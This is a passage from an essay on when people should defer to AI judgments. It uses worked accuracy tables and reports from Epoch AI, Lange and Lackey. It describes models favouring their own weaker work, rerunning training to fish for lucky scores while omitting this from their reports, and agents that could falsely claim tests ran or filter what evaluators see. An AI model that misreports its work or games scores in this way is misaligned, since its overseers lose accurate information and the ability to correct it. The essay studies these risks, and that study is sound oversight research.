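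Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that replacement is riskier with AI than with human experts. An AI with an impressive record may seem to have already considered the user's own reasons when it hasn't. It may also lack the signs, such as hesitation or visibly bad reasoning, that help people notice when a human expert is working beyond their competence.

### When the question is about the AI itself

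Now suppose the AI is right 20% of the time on questions about its own conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it reported or went beyond its instructions, and 95% of the time on all other questions. Questions about its conduct make up 5% of the total, and the evaluator is right 70% of the time on both kinds.

| Policy | Other questions | The AI's own conduct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator judges alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
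| She defers on everything | 95% | 20% | 91.25% |
| She defers except on the AI's conduct | 95% | 70% | 93.75% |

Deferring on every question raises her overall accuracy by more than 21 points, but it cuts her accuracy to 20% on the questions where oversight matters most. Oversight matters most there because she would use those questions to judge whether to keep trusting the AI. Complete deference would pass a test based only on overall accuracy unless such questions made up more than a third of the total.

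Weighting mistakes by the harm they do changes this. Over 1,000 questions, complete deference prevents 237.5 mistakes on ordinary questions and adds 25 on questions about the AI's conduct. If a mistake about the AI's conduct does more than 9.5 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, complete deference leaves the evaluator worse off than judging alone. In either case, the third policy does better than complete deference.

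The evaluator could be right 80% of the time by reversing the AI's answers about itself, but those answers may carry no information. The AI may be right 20% of the time only because it always reports good conduct and behaved well in 20% of the cases. Reversing its answers would then mean assuming misconduct every time, so she wouldn't notice if its conduct improved.

These rates are invented, but there is evidence that current models are less reliable judges of their own work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. An evaluator who let such a model choose between its draft and a colleague's would tend to get the worse one.

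In another experiment, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a new method for training AI. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours. The better result achieved 15% of the improvement from a method that human researchers had published. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a higher score. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. Owen and Bye note that the models' accounts of their methods weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods didn't help, weren't new, or both.

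This was one task, and Owen and Bye couldn't tell how far the behavior was deliberate. But the evaluator would have formed a false view of the research by trusting the reports, whatever caused the omissions.

The first premise also needs care on ordinary questions, because a model's record in one kind of work is weak evidence of how well it will do in another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the staff tests, the leading models scored 65% on average on tasks such as graphic design and planning research.

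### Trusting a check instead of the AI

For some kinds of work, the evaluator doesn't need to trust the AI. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step. A proof that passes is equally valid whether the AI is right 95% of the time or 20%. People do have to trust the checker, but it is the same for every proof, and other mathematicians can examine it.

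They also have to make sure that the AI proved the right statement. Suppose it proves that the card patch never causes a double charge when the shop's program retries within 24 hours. Even if the proof is flawless, the patch could be unsafe, because the program sometimes waits three days to retry. Someone who knows the shop has to read the statement, but they can skip the proof.

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why such checks need information from outside the AI's own records. If two situations would leave exactly the same record, they can't be told apart from the record alone, however many monitors read it. A reference to a real paper can look just like a reference to an invented one, so someone has to look the paper up. They cite a finding that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 referred to work that doesn't exist.

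This also limits what a second AI can add. If it reads the first agent's report that all tests passed, both AIs are relying on the same report. A log from a system that the agent cannot edit provides an independent check.

Long tasks need checks along the way. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones were right, it has a $0.95^{13}\approx0.51$ chance of completing 13 steps without a mistake. By Li and colleagues' method, a developer who wants at least an even chance of no mistakes between checks should check at least every 13 steps and before any irreversible action. The agent may correct some of its own mistakes, but a reviewer who defers on a whole project because the agent is usually right about single questions is relying on a success rate much lower than 95%.

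### Deferring on moral questions

No proof checker can determine whether faster payments are worth a few double charges. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's point that people can most easily identify experts when they have an independent check on who gets things right, and that no such check exists for moral expertise. An AI's record on payment rules can't serve as that check on its judgment about the tradeoff.

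Moral deference can still make sense between people. Lackey gives the example of someone who is bad at noticing sexism and has a colleague who is very good at it. Weighing the colleague's word against their own biased impressions would make them less accurate. Paulina Sliwa adds that further reflection gives people a chance to rationalize good advice away, so moral advice is valuable partly because it can end deliberation.

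This is harder to apply to an AI. The experiments on moral advice showed that a chatbot can make people stricter or more lenient depending on its instructions. A reviewer who deferred to such a chatbot might really be deferring to whoever wrote its instructions.

Lackey suggests that people can tell who explains the issues clearly, listens well and takes their concerns seriously, even when nobody can tell which expert is right. A hospital's ethics consultant, for instance, needs to do all of them as well as have sound judgment. But these skills are poor evidence that an AI trained on human approval is reliable, because that training rewards seeming clear and attentive whether or not the advice is good. The reviewer can still use the AI to find considerations she has missed, and then decide for herself how much they matter.

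### Whether people's trust follows reliability

Deference helps only if people trust the AI more where it is more reliable. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed evidence on whether they do. In a quiz run by Liu and colleagues, people grew warier of Claude mainly when it argued for wrong answers. But in the first study by Costello and colleagues, trust in AI rose more when the model promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

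In both studies, people spent only a short time with the model and had little chance to learn how reliable it was. A reviewer who works with one agent for a year might do better if she finds out when it was wrong. She would probably hear about a patch that charged customers twice, but perhaps never about a test the agent falsely claimed to have run. She could therefore learn how much to trust the agent's payment code and still trust its conduct far too much.

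### Losing the ability to judge

The evaluator in the table can keep her 70% accuracy in judging the AI's conduct only if she stays in practice. Li and colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation", that automating a job takes away operators' chances to practice and leaves them with the hardest cases. Lange argues that experts would stay engaged and lose their skills more slowly if they weighed an AI's answers instead of letting those answers replace their own reasons. This is plausible, but Lange doesn't support it with measurements, and an expert who weighs the AI's view but always ends up agreeing may also get little practice.

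Suppose that after two years of deferring on everything else, the evaluator's accuracy on the AI's conduct falls from 70% to 55%. Her overall accuracy drops only from 93.75% to 93%, so a developer who watched only that figure would hardly notice. She would also be less able to cope if a new version of the AI turned out to be worse. Lackey similarly points out that people who lose faith in an authority after relying on it completely may have stopped gathering their own evidence and have little to fall back on.

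One remedy is to have the evaluator judge some cases before she sees the AI's answer. This keeps her in practice, and if the developer later finds out the correct answers, it can measure how reliable she and the AI each are. These cases should include extra ones about the AI's conduct, because a random sample of 100 questions would contain only about five of them, too few to learn much from.

### When deference is warranted

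Lange would have users withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the area in which the AI has been validated, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or if the user has reasons that the AI may not have considered. Otherwise, Lange would have them defer.

That default seems too generous when the AI depends on the user's approval. An agent that controls what the evaluator sees can keep all four warnings from reaching her. It would be safer to require positive evidence before she defers:

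- Someone other than the AI has measured the current version's reliability on questions like this one.
- The answer doesn't assess the AI's own conduct or work, or that of a competitor.
- The evaluator has told the AI anything relevant that it might not know.
- She will find out about serious mistakes, and can still judge such questions without the AI.
- The AI won her trust honestly, and told her where it is unreliable.

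How reliable the AI must be depends on the decision. If approving an unsound patch does 19 times as much harm as approving a sound one does good, approving a patch with a 95% chance of being sound only breaks even on average. If the relative harm is any greater, the reviewer needs a further check, no matter how much better the AI is than she is at judging patches.

An agent can meet these conditions on some questions and not on others in the same code review. If the developer has checked the agent's answers about payment rules against the payment company's documentation and found 95% of them correct, the agent may fairly encourage the reviewer to accept its next answer about those rules. If the agent asks for the same trust about whether it ran the tests, the reviewer should check the log instead of relying on the agent's claim.
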